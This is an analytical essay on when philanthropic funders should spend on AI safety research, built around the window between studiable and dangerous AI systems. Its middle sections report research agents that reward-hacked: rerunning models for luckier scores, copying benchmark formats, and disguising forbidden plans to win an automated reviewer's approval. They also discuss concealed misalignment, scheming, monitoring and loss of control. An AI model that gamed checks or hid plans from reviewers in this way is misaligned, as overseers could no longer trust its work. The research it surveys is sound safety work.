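# The Window Between Studiable and Dangerous AI Systems, and When to Spend Safety Money

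## The case for holding back AI safety money

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The harm considered here is existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Philanthropic foundations fund some of this research, and they must decide when to spend their money as well as what to spend it on. A foundation with $100 million, for example, can pay researchers to study today's AI systems, or it can invest the money and fund research later, when stronger systems exist. It can spend each dollar only once, and any money it hasn't spent before a catastrophe can't help prevent it.

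The case for waiting depends on there being a window in which AI systems are worth studying but can't yet do irreparable damage. The window opens with the first studiable system, one capable enough that research on it yields safety knowledge that still holds for dangerous systems. It closes with the first dangerous system, one that could cause an existential catastrophe if its safety measures failed.

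Existential hazard is the chance per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Suppose it is 0.1% a year for eight years and then 10% a year for two. The probability of surviving the decade is 0.999⁸ × 0.9², or about 0.804, so the total risk is about 19.6%, nearly all of it from the last two years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) lists focusing on cumulative risk instead of risk per period as a common mistake in valuing work to reduce such risk.

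A spending path is how much of the fund the foundation spends at each date, and the reserve is the money it holds back to spend inside the window. Both depend on diminishing returns, because each extra dollar spent in the same period buys less research than the one before. An exponent between 0 and 1 measures how quickly returns diminish, and a lower exponent means a sharper decline. At an exponent of 0.5, four times the money in a given year buys only twice the research. This gives a funder a reason to spread its spending over time, so it needs a stronger reason to concentrate it.

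### Five premises

The argument for a reserve supplies such a reason if all of the following hold.

1. Most of the existential hazard falls around the arrival of very capable AI.
2. A dollar buys more useful safety research once capable systems exist.
3. There is a window between the first studiable systems and the first dangerous ones.
4. Money can become research inside that window.
5. The funder will recognise the window and will still have the money.

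The fullest recent statement of the case comes from Ajeya Cotra, who in 2024 led technical AI safety grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, she discussed having billions of dollars ready for "crunch time", the period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, and then spending it very fast on AI labour for protective work. She said explicitly that funders should not put off everything until then.

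Premise 1 gives the funder a date to save for, which not every risk has. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* points out that asteroid risk stays roughly constant over time, and a funder who saves against a constant risk does nothing about the risk in each year that passes. A risk that rises and then stays high also weakens the case for saving, because a civilisation that survives the window faces the same odds the next year. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that pessimism about risk tends, for a range of modelling assumptions, to weaken the case for reducing it. A reserve looks best if the risk peaks and then falls.

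If premise 2 fails, waiting earns the funder investment returns and little else. There are two reasons to believe the premise, which people often conflate. Capable systems may be more useful to study, because they show the behaviour that researchers need to understand, and they may also be better workers. Cotra's case rests mostly on the second reason. She said that more than 80% of her organisation's grant money went to salaries, and that within a few years it might do better to spend most of that money on AI labour. Her interval therefore starts at a different point from the window defined above. It begins when AI systems can transform safety research by doing it, which could be well after they first become worth studying. She also described an unlucky case in which systems become superb at AI research while remaining poor at everything else, including safety research. The available time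 would then be passing without any gain in safety researchers' productivity. She worried less about this for the large part of safety research that resembles ordinary machine learning, and more for work such as negotiation or moral philosophy.

Premise 3 differs from the others in that a bare yes is not enough. If the first studiable system is already dangerous, or becomes so within days, the reserve has no occasion for its use, and the funder would have done better to spend everything beforehand. If the window exists, its length still decides how much the reserve can buy. With an exponent of 0.5, $100 million spent evenly over two years buys nearly three times as much research as the same $100 million spent in three months. Cotra put her own requirement at a default length of at least six months or a year, with enough warning that people notice the approach. She considered even twelve months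 too short to get everything in order and hoped for a deliberate slowdown. The length also feeds back into the remaining premises, since a window of three years forgives a slow grant committee and a window of three months does not. (The formulas for the best path come later; the direction of the effect is already plain.)

Premise 4 can fail even while the window is open. A leading AI company might keep its best system to itself, or charge as much for access as the same computing power could earn in training the next system. Cotra guessed that the early part of crunch time would remain fairly commercial, with the top few companies about a month apart, but she was very unsure about what would follow. A funder can partly protect itself against high prices by holding shares in chip makers, which should rise when computing power becomes expensive, but the shares won't help if no company will sell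 access to its best systems.

The remaining premise, premise 5, concerns the funder itself. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, imagined a foundation that sees early signs of an intelligence explosion but dithers for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra found this entirely plausible. A funder that fails to recognise the window will hold its reserve throughout, which is worse than never having saved. *We need unhobbled donors* uses the same worry to argue for giving now. Organisations take years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies, and new funders may not be ready before crunch time, so giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. This seems right for trust and institutions, but less obviously so for research, because money spent studying systems is wasted if the findings turn out not to apply to dangerous ones.

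### What the argument owes to patient philanthropy

The idea that donors can do more good by waiting predates the current concern with AI. Its best-known form, patient philanthropy, has little to do with windows. It holds that donors should often invest their money for a long time, perhaps centuries, and give it away at a better moment. *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) is an interview in which the economist Philip Trammell sets out the view. At a real return of 7% a year, money roughly doubles every decade and grows about a thousandfold in a century. Doing good may also become more expensive, but Trammell thinks its price usually rises more slowly than investments grow, because people's impatience raises interest rates. If helping someone costs 4% more next year and investments return 6%, the patient donor gains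 about 2% by waiting, and the gain compounds. Later donors will also know more, and some later moment will probably be more pivotal than the present one. The risks are that a government seizes the fund or that its trustees drift from its purpose.

Less of this argument carries over to AI safety than one might expect. Over three years, a 7% return adds about 23% to a fund, which would not by itself justify forgoing three years of research. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which is sympathetic to waiting, concedes that there is no simple model or empirical finding for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Trammell made an exception for people who expect transformative AI within about a decade, saying that they face an important and fleeting opportunity and should spend a lot now. With a longer wait, he thought the question became ambiguous again. The AI version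 of the argument therefore has to rely mostly on premise 2, the claim that research will become more productive, and the improvement has to come within a few years.

Trammell's formal work is more directly useful. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) lets the cost of the good that donors provide vary over time, as it must if capable systems make research cheaper. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) considers two funders who care about the same good but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest settings, the less patient funder does all the early spending and the more patient one does all the later spending. The impatient funder also gains from moving first, since it can count on the other to cover the later years. The model includes no window and no hazard that peaks, so it should not be used directly to set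 the size of a reserve. Still, it gives a reason why a single foundation might be right to save a far larger share of its money than all funders together should, since later research is more neglected if others are already paying for today's.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calls efforts to reduce AI risk profoundly underfunded and says now is a uniquely high-impact time for new donors to enter. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) concluded from a model that funders as a group were spending too slowly. Neither claim rules out a reserve, but both make it harder for a funder to assume that others are already funding enough of the work needed now.

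### Ord's five effects

The other precursor is *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay in which the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on such risks does the most good. He identified five effects that bear on the answer.

Nearsightedness is the only consideration that favours late work. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer and then learns that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. She made no mistake given what she knew, but starting early exposed her to bad luck. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done when he wrote was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

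Course setting favours early work, because a movement heading the wrong way loses more the longer it continues. Self-improvement does too, because a degree is worth more at the start of a career than near its end, and the sooner an organisation becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse, the longer it benefits. Growth can favour early work even more strongly. He suggested that an early hour spent recruiting others could yield a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

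Serial depth also favours an early start. Some research must be done in sequence, just as a builder cannot put up the tenth storey before the ninth. This was the effect Ord was least sure of, and he noted that examples from business suggest lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord counts investment as a form of growth. He also lists money among the general-purpose resources that stay useful when people can't foresee what will matter, since its owner can decide later where to direct it. On his scheme, building a reserve is therefore a way to act early without committing to a specific use. He advised favouring course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, attracts academic attention or keeps a movement going.

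Ord's advice depended on roughly human-level AI being 25 to 35 years away. He took that range from a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of such AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Cotra, in the 80,000 Hours interview, expected AI that beats the best human experts at any task done remotely on a computer to arrive probably in the early 2030s. If she is right, most of the effects Ord described are weaker, because recruits have less time to recruit others and today's researchers can partly foresee what the systems that matter will be like. But serial depth becomes more pressing, because a two-year lead time is trivial over three decades and may be longer than the entire window.

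Trammell suggested that much of what looks like serial dependency is just diminishing returns. That is reasonable over centuries, but if a problem takes four consecutive six-month steps and the window lasts one year, no amount of money will solve it in time. Cotra similarly argued that a hundred AI systems working in parallel may all have to wait for one of them to find the first insight before any can look for the next. She advised starting now on whatever has a long lead time, such as building physical stockpiles against pandemics or making the public familiar with the idea of a treaty.

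Replying to Ord a year later, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when AI will arrive favours more direct research now. Many people will be able to work on AI that arrives late, but only those working today can prepare for AI that arrives early. Because returns diminish, extra work is worth more where less is being done. He compared AI within twenty years to AI twenty to seventy years away, using rough estimates from a handful of colleagues. The median guess was that the early case was only 0.22 times as likely, but it would receive about a tenth of the total work, and present work was about 1.5 times as relevant to it. Together, these figures made an extra unit of work on the early case about three times as valuable. A second model, in which work today attracts more work later, modestly favoured the late case. The estimates varied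 enough that swapping one colleague's numbers for another's could reverse the answer. Even so, a fairly robust lesson for a funder with a reserve is that some of the money belongs in research now if the window might open and close before the money is ready.

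## When an AI system is capable enough to study

Whether the window has opened depends on the research question, because a system can yield lasting knowledge about one safety problem and be useless for another. Reward hacking, for example, means exploiting a proxy for a goal instead of doing what the user wants, as when a coding system rewrites the tests so that its faulty program passes. Any system that developers train against an imperfect measure may do this, so researchers could begin with fairly weak ones. Deception by a system smarter than its overseers is harder to study because researchers need to examine the gap in ability between the two, and a system that its overseers can easily see through has no such gap.

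Researchers can imitate humans supervising a more capable AI by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This approach is useful, but it assumes that weak models make roughly the same kinds of mistakes as people. Some questions can't be studied even by imitation until the right kind of system exists. For example, researchers couldn't compare teams of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) with single agents until agents were able to work in teams. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found that teams produce solutions that are more effective but less aligned, meaning less faithful to what people intend, than those of single agents.

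The window opens at different times for different research questions, depending on transfer, the share of the knowledge gained on one system that still holds for a more capable one. Transfer to dangerous systems should generally rise as the systems under study get closer to them, and a question opens once transfer is high enough to justify the cost of the research. Saying that "the window has opened" is therefore a judgment about a whole list of questions. Holding money in reserve until there are better systems to study is useful only for questions that are still closed. If a question opened years ago, a funder might still wait for cheaper research, but not for a better system to study.

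### Observed failures and known designs

Capable systems may make research more productive because researchers can observe real failures in them, because their design is the one that matters, or because the systems can do some of the research. The evidence for these claims varies considerably.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman (2023) wrote that the best safety work at OpenAI, the company he runs, had come from working with its most capable models. He didn't identify the work, and he was defending a plan to build such models, so the remark is weak evidence. The history of particular failures is better evidence. By 2023 researchers had documented sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's stated belief, and jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get a model to comply. In 2024 they were investigating models that tamper with their own rewards. Several such failures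 have since become close to ordinary engineering problems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with minimal human intervention. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures that researchers can already measure with benchmarks, including power seeking, reward hacking and deception.

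In that list, "deception" means stating something under pressure that the system knows is false. The same word can also describe deceiving a more able overseer for months, which is very different. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new in the most capable systems or were too minor in weaker ones for anyone to create one. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days.

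Their own agents proposed 1,601 training methods, and monitoring flagged 39 of them as cheating. In 26 cases the agent reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that an automated reviewer would approve it (some attempts fell into more than one group). Researchers couldn't have observed this kind of cheating in a system that can't plan research. Studying more capable systems does seem to raise new questions, though sometimes with much more serious consequences, as in the security incidents of 2026.

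The design of capable AI systems was hard to predict. Altman noted that OpenAI had not at first expected scale to matter as much as it did, and that almost no one had predicted so much progress from language models trained on human text. It had come to seem less likely that intelligence would evolve among competing agents in ways people can't really observe, as an older view held. Anyone who had spent heavily on safety measures for such agents would have wasted much of the money.

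But researchers may already have this gain from waiting. The agents that Chen and colleagues ran reduced failures in small models from five families, and further runs worked on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These are all language models. If dangerous systems are too, researchers can get most of the benefit of a known design today, and funders have little reason to hold money back. If dangerous systems turn out to be something else, researchers can't yet study many of the questions, and no one can say when that will change. That possibility is hard to dismiss, given how few people foresaw today's systems.

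### AI systems as safety researchers

Language models already help develop their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether they can help alignment research as much. Wen and colleagues reported that their agents outperformed human researchers on weak-to-strong training. The August study by Chen and colleagues is broader and more useful to a funder.

Each run dealt with one failure. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent picked a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and all five agents could read the outcome before trying again. The rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, so any gain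 had to come from the method.

For each benchmark, the evaluator computed how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had covered:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline here is the untrained model's score. The agents maximised the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. If a method left any benchmark at its baseline, its overall score was zero, so it couldn't succeed by exploiting a single test. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

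For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. It also did better in nearly all of the audits with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 that didn't.

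The contest was uneven because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour and pay a human researcher $150 an hour, about 37 times as much. The hourly ratio overstates the agents' cost advantage because five of them work at once and make many failed attempts. Running five agents for 6.4 hours costs about $128, while one eight-hour human proposal costs $1,200, about nine times as much. Neither total includes the cost of computing power for training.

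A second experiment came closer to what would happen inside the window. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly ahead of it on a general capability index (158 to 156), and could change only the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best attempt, which used about 2,400 examples, reached an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. So a slightly weaker system can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, at least where an audit can measure the result.

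Much safety research has no such measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect changes in the data fed to a model built for tables. They gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

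The human graders rejected both agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was fine. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, which most of the study's collaborators had not expected. But they showed poor judgment, dropping their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Other AI systems reviewed both agents' work and identified many of the faults the human graders later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent.

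Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had their own answers to the same questions, knew an AI system had written the work. Repeating one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

Both studies relied mainly on Opus 4.8, so the model's general ability can't explain why one result was so much better. The obvious difference is the task. The model could improve a number that someone else had chosen, but it could not reliably decide what was worth measuring or when an approach had failed. This is Cotra's unlucky case of uneven abilities, except that here the strong and weak abilities are both part of safety research.

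Automated alignment research could make developers confident that the next system is safe when it isn't, which would be worse than slow progress. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes important tasks on which people can't easily tell good work from bad. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, even if no system attempts sabotage. In that case, spending more would increase developers' false confidence along with the amount of research.

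*Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a partly hopeful answer. Automated researchers could do a lot of empirical work on evaluation itself, including finding better ways to supervise systems and to detect scheming, in which a system hides its real aims. This would gradually make more safety research checkable. That hope seems reasonable, but it makes the evaluation work urgent, because later research can't safely become cheap until someone has done that work.

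### Whether findings carry over to stronger systems

The best direct evidence on transfer is encouraging, but it covers only small increases in model size. Chen and colleagues applied methods their agents had developed on small models to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains survived, though even the largest of these models was not a dangerous system. They also found that improving a single benchmark did not improve performance generally, so transfer depends partly on how broadly researchers test. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that no one checked whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer may well carry out.

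Losses that look modest at each step can compound. If 80% of what researchers learn survives each new generation of systems, then after five generations 0.8⁵, or about a third, is left. At 63% per generation, only a tenth is left. (This assumes that each generation discards the same share of what remains, which real knowledge need not do.)

Two AI safety researchers, Buck Shlegeris and John Wentworth, discussed whether early AI systems even show the problems that matter. Their exchange centered on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly automating AI research to far exceeding human experts, though Shlegeris counted from an earlier point. By slow takeoff, he meant that AI would already be a very big deal before anyone built artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He argued that in that case, many aspects of the alignment problem will first appear in systems that can't cause an existential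 catastrophe, and companies will have commercial reasons to work on those problems. People motivated by existential risk should therefore look ahead for the parts that industry will neglect. In a fast takeoff, he argued, the danger never becomes much more obvious, and these people have to do most of the research themselves.

Wentworth agreed that the problems would appear early but denied that this would make the danger more obvious, because developers will by default train systems to conceal them. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours whatever they rate highly. A model can therefore earn a high rating for an answer that only seems right. Shlegeris answered that people do notice slight misalignment in products they use a lot, and that small catastrophes would also make the risk plainer. He said most machine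 learning researchers already agreed that Facebook's news feed was optimised for clicks in a way that users somewhat disliked. Wentworth thought this was the wrong kind of example, because if customers can see a problem, the company will keep adjusting the product until they can't. He argued that the problems no one sees would remain, and that fixing the visible ones might create subtler ones.

Events have supported Shlegeris's prediction about industry. An AI company now uses agents to reduce ten kinds of failure that researchers found in systems well short of AGI. Wentworth's objection is harder to test, because successful concealment leaves no record. Monitoring caught eight attempts to mislead a reviewer, but we don't know how many it missed. Training against benchmarks is the process Wentworth was worried about. The unseen benchmark and the Petri audits partly answer him, because the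 agents had not trained against either, but both test for faults that researchers already knew to look for.

On both positions, a funder should pay for finding faults that customers don't notice. Shlegeris expects companies to pay for work on the visible problems, which makes philanthropic money more useful elsewhere, while Wentworth thinks the visible problems were never the main danger. They differ over the reserve because, on Wentworth's view, more capable systems may be better at hiding the relevant failures, so waiting for them could make this research harder.

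Research on systems no more capable than today's may also keep its value, however little they resemble dangerous ones, because they could be the most capable models that developers trust. Developers may be unable to verify that much stronger models aren't working against them, and would then use the trusted models to monitor the stronger ones. Some experiments also need a trusted model. For example, researchers can test a method for detecting hidden misalignment by deliberately training a fault into a model and checking whether the method can tell the altered model from the original. If the original is already misaligned, the comparison can't show whether the method works.

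Cost is another reason researchers inside the window might do much of their work on systems like today's. Once AI labour is plentiful, computing power for experiments may become the main constraint, and small models are cheap to run. Suppose an experiment costs $100,000 to run on the best available system, plus $1,000 of AI labour to design. If $10,000 of AI labour can produce an equally informative version on a model that costs a hundredth as much to run, the total falls from $101,000 to $11,000. If researchers do work on systems like today's, the methods and test environments people build for them now would still be useful.

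Institutional work may hold up less well over time. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that if the world changes a lot before superhuman AI arrives, earlier work on institutions or public policy might be irrelevant by the time it matters. Particular organisations may not survive in a useful form, though people who have thought about the problems might still be well placed to suggest solutions. This complicates the case for giving early to build trust with policymakers, because a slow takeoff leaves more time to use that trust but also more time for it to become obsolete.

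### Whether early work adds or multiplies

Even if early findings do carry over, AI systems may later produce so much research that the early contribution hardly matters. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) describes two models of this. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain total amount of research, and AI systems do more of it than humans. In the multiplicative model, AI systems do the research under human direction, and how much they achieve depends on how well the humans understand the subject. In that case, research experience that people gain today could be worth ten times as much in the critical period when AI systems do the research.

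Suppose human understanding is 5 units and AI labour is 100. One more unit of understanding raises their sum from 105 to 106, or about 1%, but raises their product from 500 to 600, or 20%.

It also changes how much a funder should save. Let B be its fund and x the amount it spends on understanding now. Let K be the understanding that already exists, measured by what it cost, and L what others will spend on AI labour later. Each later dollar buys a units of AI labour. In the additive model the total is K + x + a(L + B − x), and whenever a is above 1 the funder should save everything. In the multiplicative model it is (K + x) × a(L + B − x), which is greatest when

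x = (B + L − K) / 2

with x kept between zero and B. The price of AI labour has dropped out. However cheap that labour becomes, it makes early understanding more valuable in the same proportion. Others' later spending does matter: if L exceeds K by at least B, the funder should spend its whole fund now.

Neither model fits all of safety research. The additive model looks closer for failures with good benchmarks, since human ideas didn't improve the agents' results in the study by Chen and colleagues. For open-ended questions, the multiplicative model looks closer, because the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues lacked judgment that an experienced supervisor might have supplied.

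A reply to the 2025 essay accepts that oversight limits what AI labour can achieve but doubts that subject knowledge will be scarce for long. It argues that the bigger obstacle will be that developers can't deploy their strongest models safely, and that better monitoring would let them do so and help with every research topic at once. The essay's author answered that no one can measure the chance of catastrophe well enough to say when a monitoring method has made deployment safe, and that only fundamental research could change this. The reply's list of what to fund beforehand is still sensible: whatever makes it safe to use AI labour, work that AI will not speed up much (such as policy and very conceptual research), and problems that a few years of human effort could turn into ones that AI can take over.

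### How large the multiplier might be

The productivity multiplier is how many times as much research the same rate of spending buys inside the window as before it, counting only research that carries over to dangerous systems. If the same money buys three times as many findings inside the window, and 60% of them hold for dangerous systems instead of 20%, the multiplier is nine.

Most of the available numbers are opinions. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, which implies a figure above 1. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more specific in a comment that a reader quoted in a discussion of Altman's statement. He thought most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe, though he said the average difference was smaller. He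 also gave an example in which later years were twice as good as present ones. Both of his figures are several years old, and some of the improvement he expected may have happened since.

| View or evidence | Implied multiplier | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Above 10 | Specific research done in 2014 |
| Christiano | 10 or more for most work, lower on average | Work done up to the time of his comment |
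| Chen and colleagues | About 9 to 37, in labour cost alone | Failures with good benchmarks |
| Kirgis and colleagues | No clear gain yet | Open-ended research by agents without supervision |

The entries for the two experiments are inferred from their results, since neither measured a multiplier. If a share s of a whole research programme's work becomes r times cheaper, the rest costs the same as before, and progress needs both in fixed proportions, the same budget buys 1 / ((1 − s) + s/r) times as much. With r at 37, that multiplier is about 1.9 if half of the work becomes cheaper, 4.5 if four fifths does, and 8 if nine tenths does. A multiplier of ten would require more than 92% of the work to become cheaper. A funder that could concentrate on the cheaper work would do better, provided that this work was also what reduced the danger.

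Companies and other funders will probably spend more as the danger gets closer, and Christiano expected safety investment to increase greatly. With an exponent of 0.5, a ninefold rise in total spending cuts the value of an extra dollar to a third. A multiplier of ten would then be worth only about 3.3 to a single foundation, and with a multiplier of two, a dollar spent later would be worth less than a dollar spent now.

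Before allowing for this crowding, the multiplier is plausibly between 1 and 10, and most plausibly between 2 and 5 for a mixed programme. These ranges are judgments. The multiplier would be near 1 if AI systems still can't do the open-ended work during the window, and it could fall below 1 if automated research produces errors that no one detects. It would be near 10 only if AI systems take over more than nine tenths of the work or today's findings carry over very poorly.

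## When an AI system becomes dangerous

The window closes once a system could cause an existential catastrophe if its safety measures failed. Whether it does depends on its capability, disposition and opportunity. Capability is what it could achieve if it tried. Disposition is what it tends to do, including how readily it complies with harmful requests. Opportunity is what it has access to, such as the internet, money or people willing to follow its instructions. A system that its developers have isolated may have the capability to cause a catastrophe but not the opportunity.

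A system's good disposition and its secure confinement both count as safety measures, because developers have to produce them and either can fail. By that definition, a confined system with the necessary capability is already dangerous, however small the chance that it escapes. Capability therefore determines when the window closes, while disposition and opportunity largely determine how much risk there is afterward.

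### Misuse and loss of control

An AI system can be dangerous through misuse, when a person deliberately uses it to cause harm, or through loss of control, when it acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI designed its safeguards for Astra, its most capable model, with both risks in mind, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Misuse can require less capability than loss of control, because the person supplies the plan and the materials and the system only has to provide what the person lacks. If a system could provide the missing expertise for a catastrophic weapon but couldn't act alone against people trying to stop it, the window would be closed for misuse but still open for loss of control.

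The hazards also start at different times. Outsiders can't misuse a system until they have access to it, so a company can keep that hazard low by not releasing the system and preventing its theft. Loss of control can happen while the company is still training or testing the system. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that recent events had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Holding back a release therefore gives researchers more time to safely study misuse than loss of control.

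### State hazard and step hazard

The word "could" in the definition of a dangerous system hides a question of degree. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated two sources of danger that help to answer it. State hazard is the danger per month of having a system of a given capability. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from building a stronger system whose properties no one yet knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines them in one equation:

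hazard per month = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard and v is the capability developers add per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, on a scale where adding about 0.69 halves the hazard.

Slowing down spreads the same gain in capability over more months, which adds state hazard. The total step hazard stays the same unless researchers use the time to learn something. Suppose the state hazard is 0.5% a month and the next gain in capability carries a step hazard of 5%, however long it takes. The cumulative hazard is 2% + 5% = 7% over four months and 6% + 5% = 11% over twelve. If the extra eight months of research don't reduce the state hazard, they must cut the step hazard from 5% to 1% to break even. A longer window gives a funder more time to buy research, but it also prolongs everyone's exposure to the systems under study.

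In Gan's numerical scenario, the danger builds gradually over 18 months, from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that going through this period at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that half of the hazard is state hazard. The total hazard starts at about 0.5% a month and ends at a rate that, if it stayed constant, would give a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month. Because the curve has no point where a harmless system becomes dangerous, someone has to choose the level of hazard that counts as the closing edge of the window. The dates below come from solving Gan's equations for three levels.

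| Hazard chosen as the edge | Month reached with no safety knowledge | Month reached with the knowledge built at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a month | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 5% a month | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| 10% a month | 12.0 | 14.9 |

The middle column is closer to the definition of a dangerous system, which is conditional on safety measures failing. Raising the level from 1% to 10% moves the edge by more than eight months, but raising it from 5% to 10% moves it by about two. Two people who disagree about tolerable risk could therefore disagree, for almost half of the period, about whether the window is still open. They could also disagree because they expect different amounts of danger overall. If the chance of catastrophe over the whole period were 10% instead of 75%, the protected hazard wouldn't reach 1% a month until about month 15.5. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates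 of 5% to 10%, though the surveys covered different periods and outcomes.

Different actors also have reasons to accept different levels of risk. *A simple model of AI deployment risk* considers when to deploy a superintelligent system that could protect humanity from other threats. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a successful deployment grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly background risk of extinction. If deployment risk falls by a fraction d each year and background risk is b a year, the best time to deploy is when deployment risk has fallen to b / (b + d). With d at 10% and b at 0.1%, that threshold is about 1%. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would accept a deployment risk of about 9%. Safety research could then backfire, because a published technique might lower the risk enough for a self-interested actor to deploy while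 it is still too high for humanity as a whole.

The background risk may not stay constant either. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, reports his judgment that the state risks of the world before advanced AI are low compared with the step risk from AI. But Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that systems just short of artificial general intelligence could make the world more dangerous by spreading the ability to make bioweapons or by provoking a major war. On these views, a year of delay before the window is cheaper than a year of delay inside it. (His 2026 paper counts only the interests of people alive today, including their deaths from ordinary causes, so its preference for short waits isn't only about existential hazard.)

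### When faster progress is safer

If the danger comes from remaining in a risky state, moving through that state quickly might be safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes this argument about technology in general. In its simplest model, the hazard, or yearly chance of catastrophe, depends only on the level of technology, and a growing civilisation passes through every level once. The risk at each level is the hazard multiplied by the time spent there. Ten years at 0.1% a year add up to a risk of about 1%, and moving twice as fast halves that. If the civilisation stagnates permanently at a level with any positive hazard, catastrophe is eventually certain.

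Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so growth leads people to reduce the risk sooner. In their illustration, humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival, and jumping ahead ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In a later version of the paper (2025), they add that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

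The argument requires the hazard to eventually fall towards zero fast enough for its total to be finite, since otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. It also requires policy to respond reasonably well to danger. The result is less clear when the danger comes from developing technology instead of having it. Speed doesn't change the total risk if each new development carries a fixed risk, but going faster can raise it if developments are more dangerous when they happen together.

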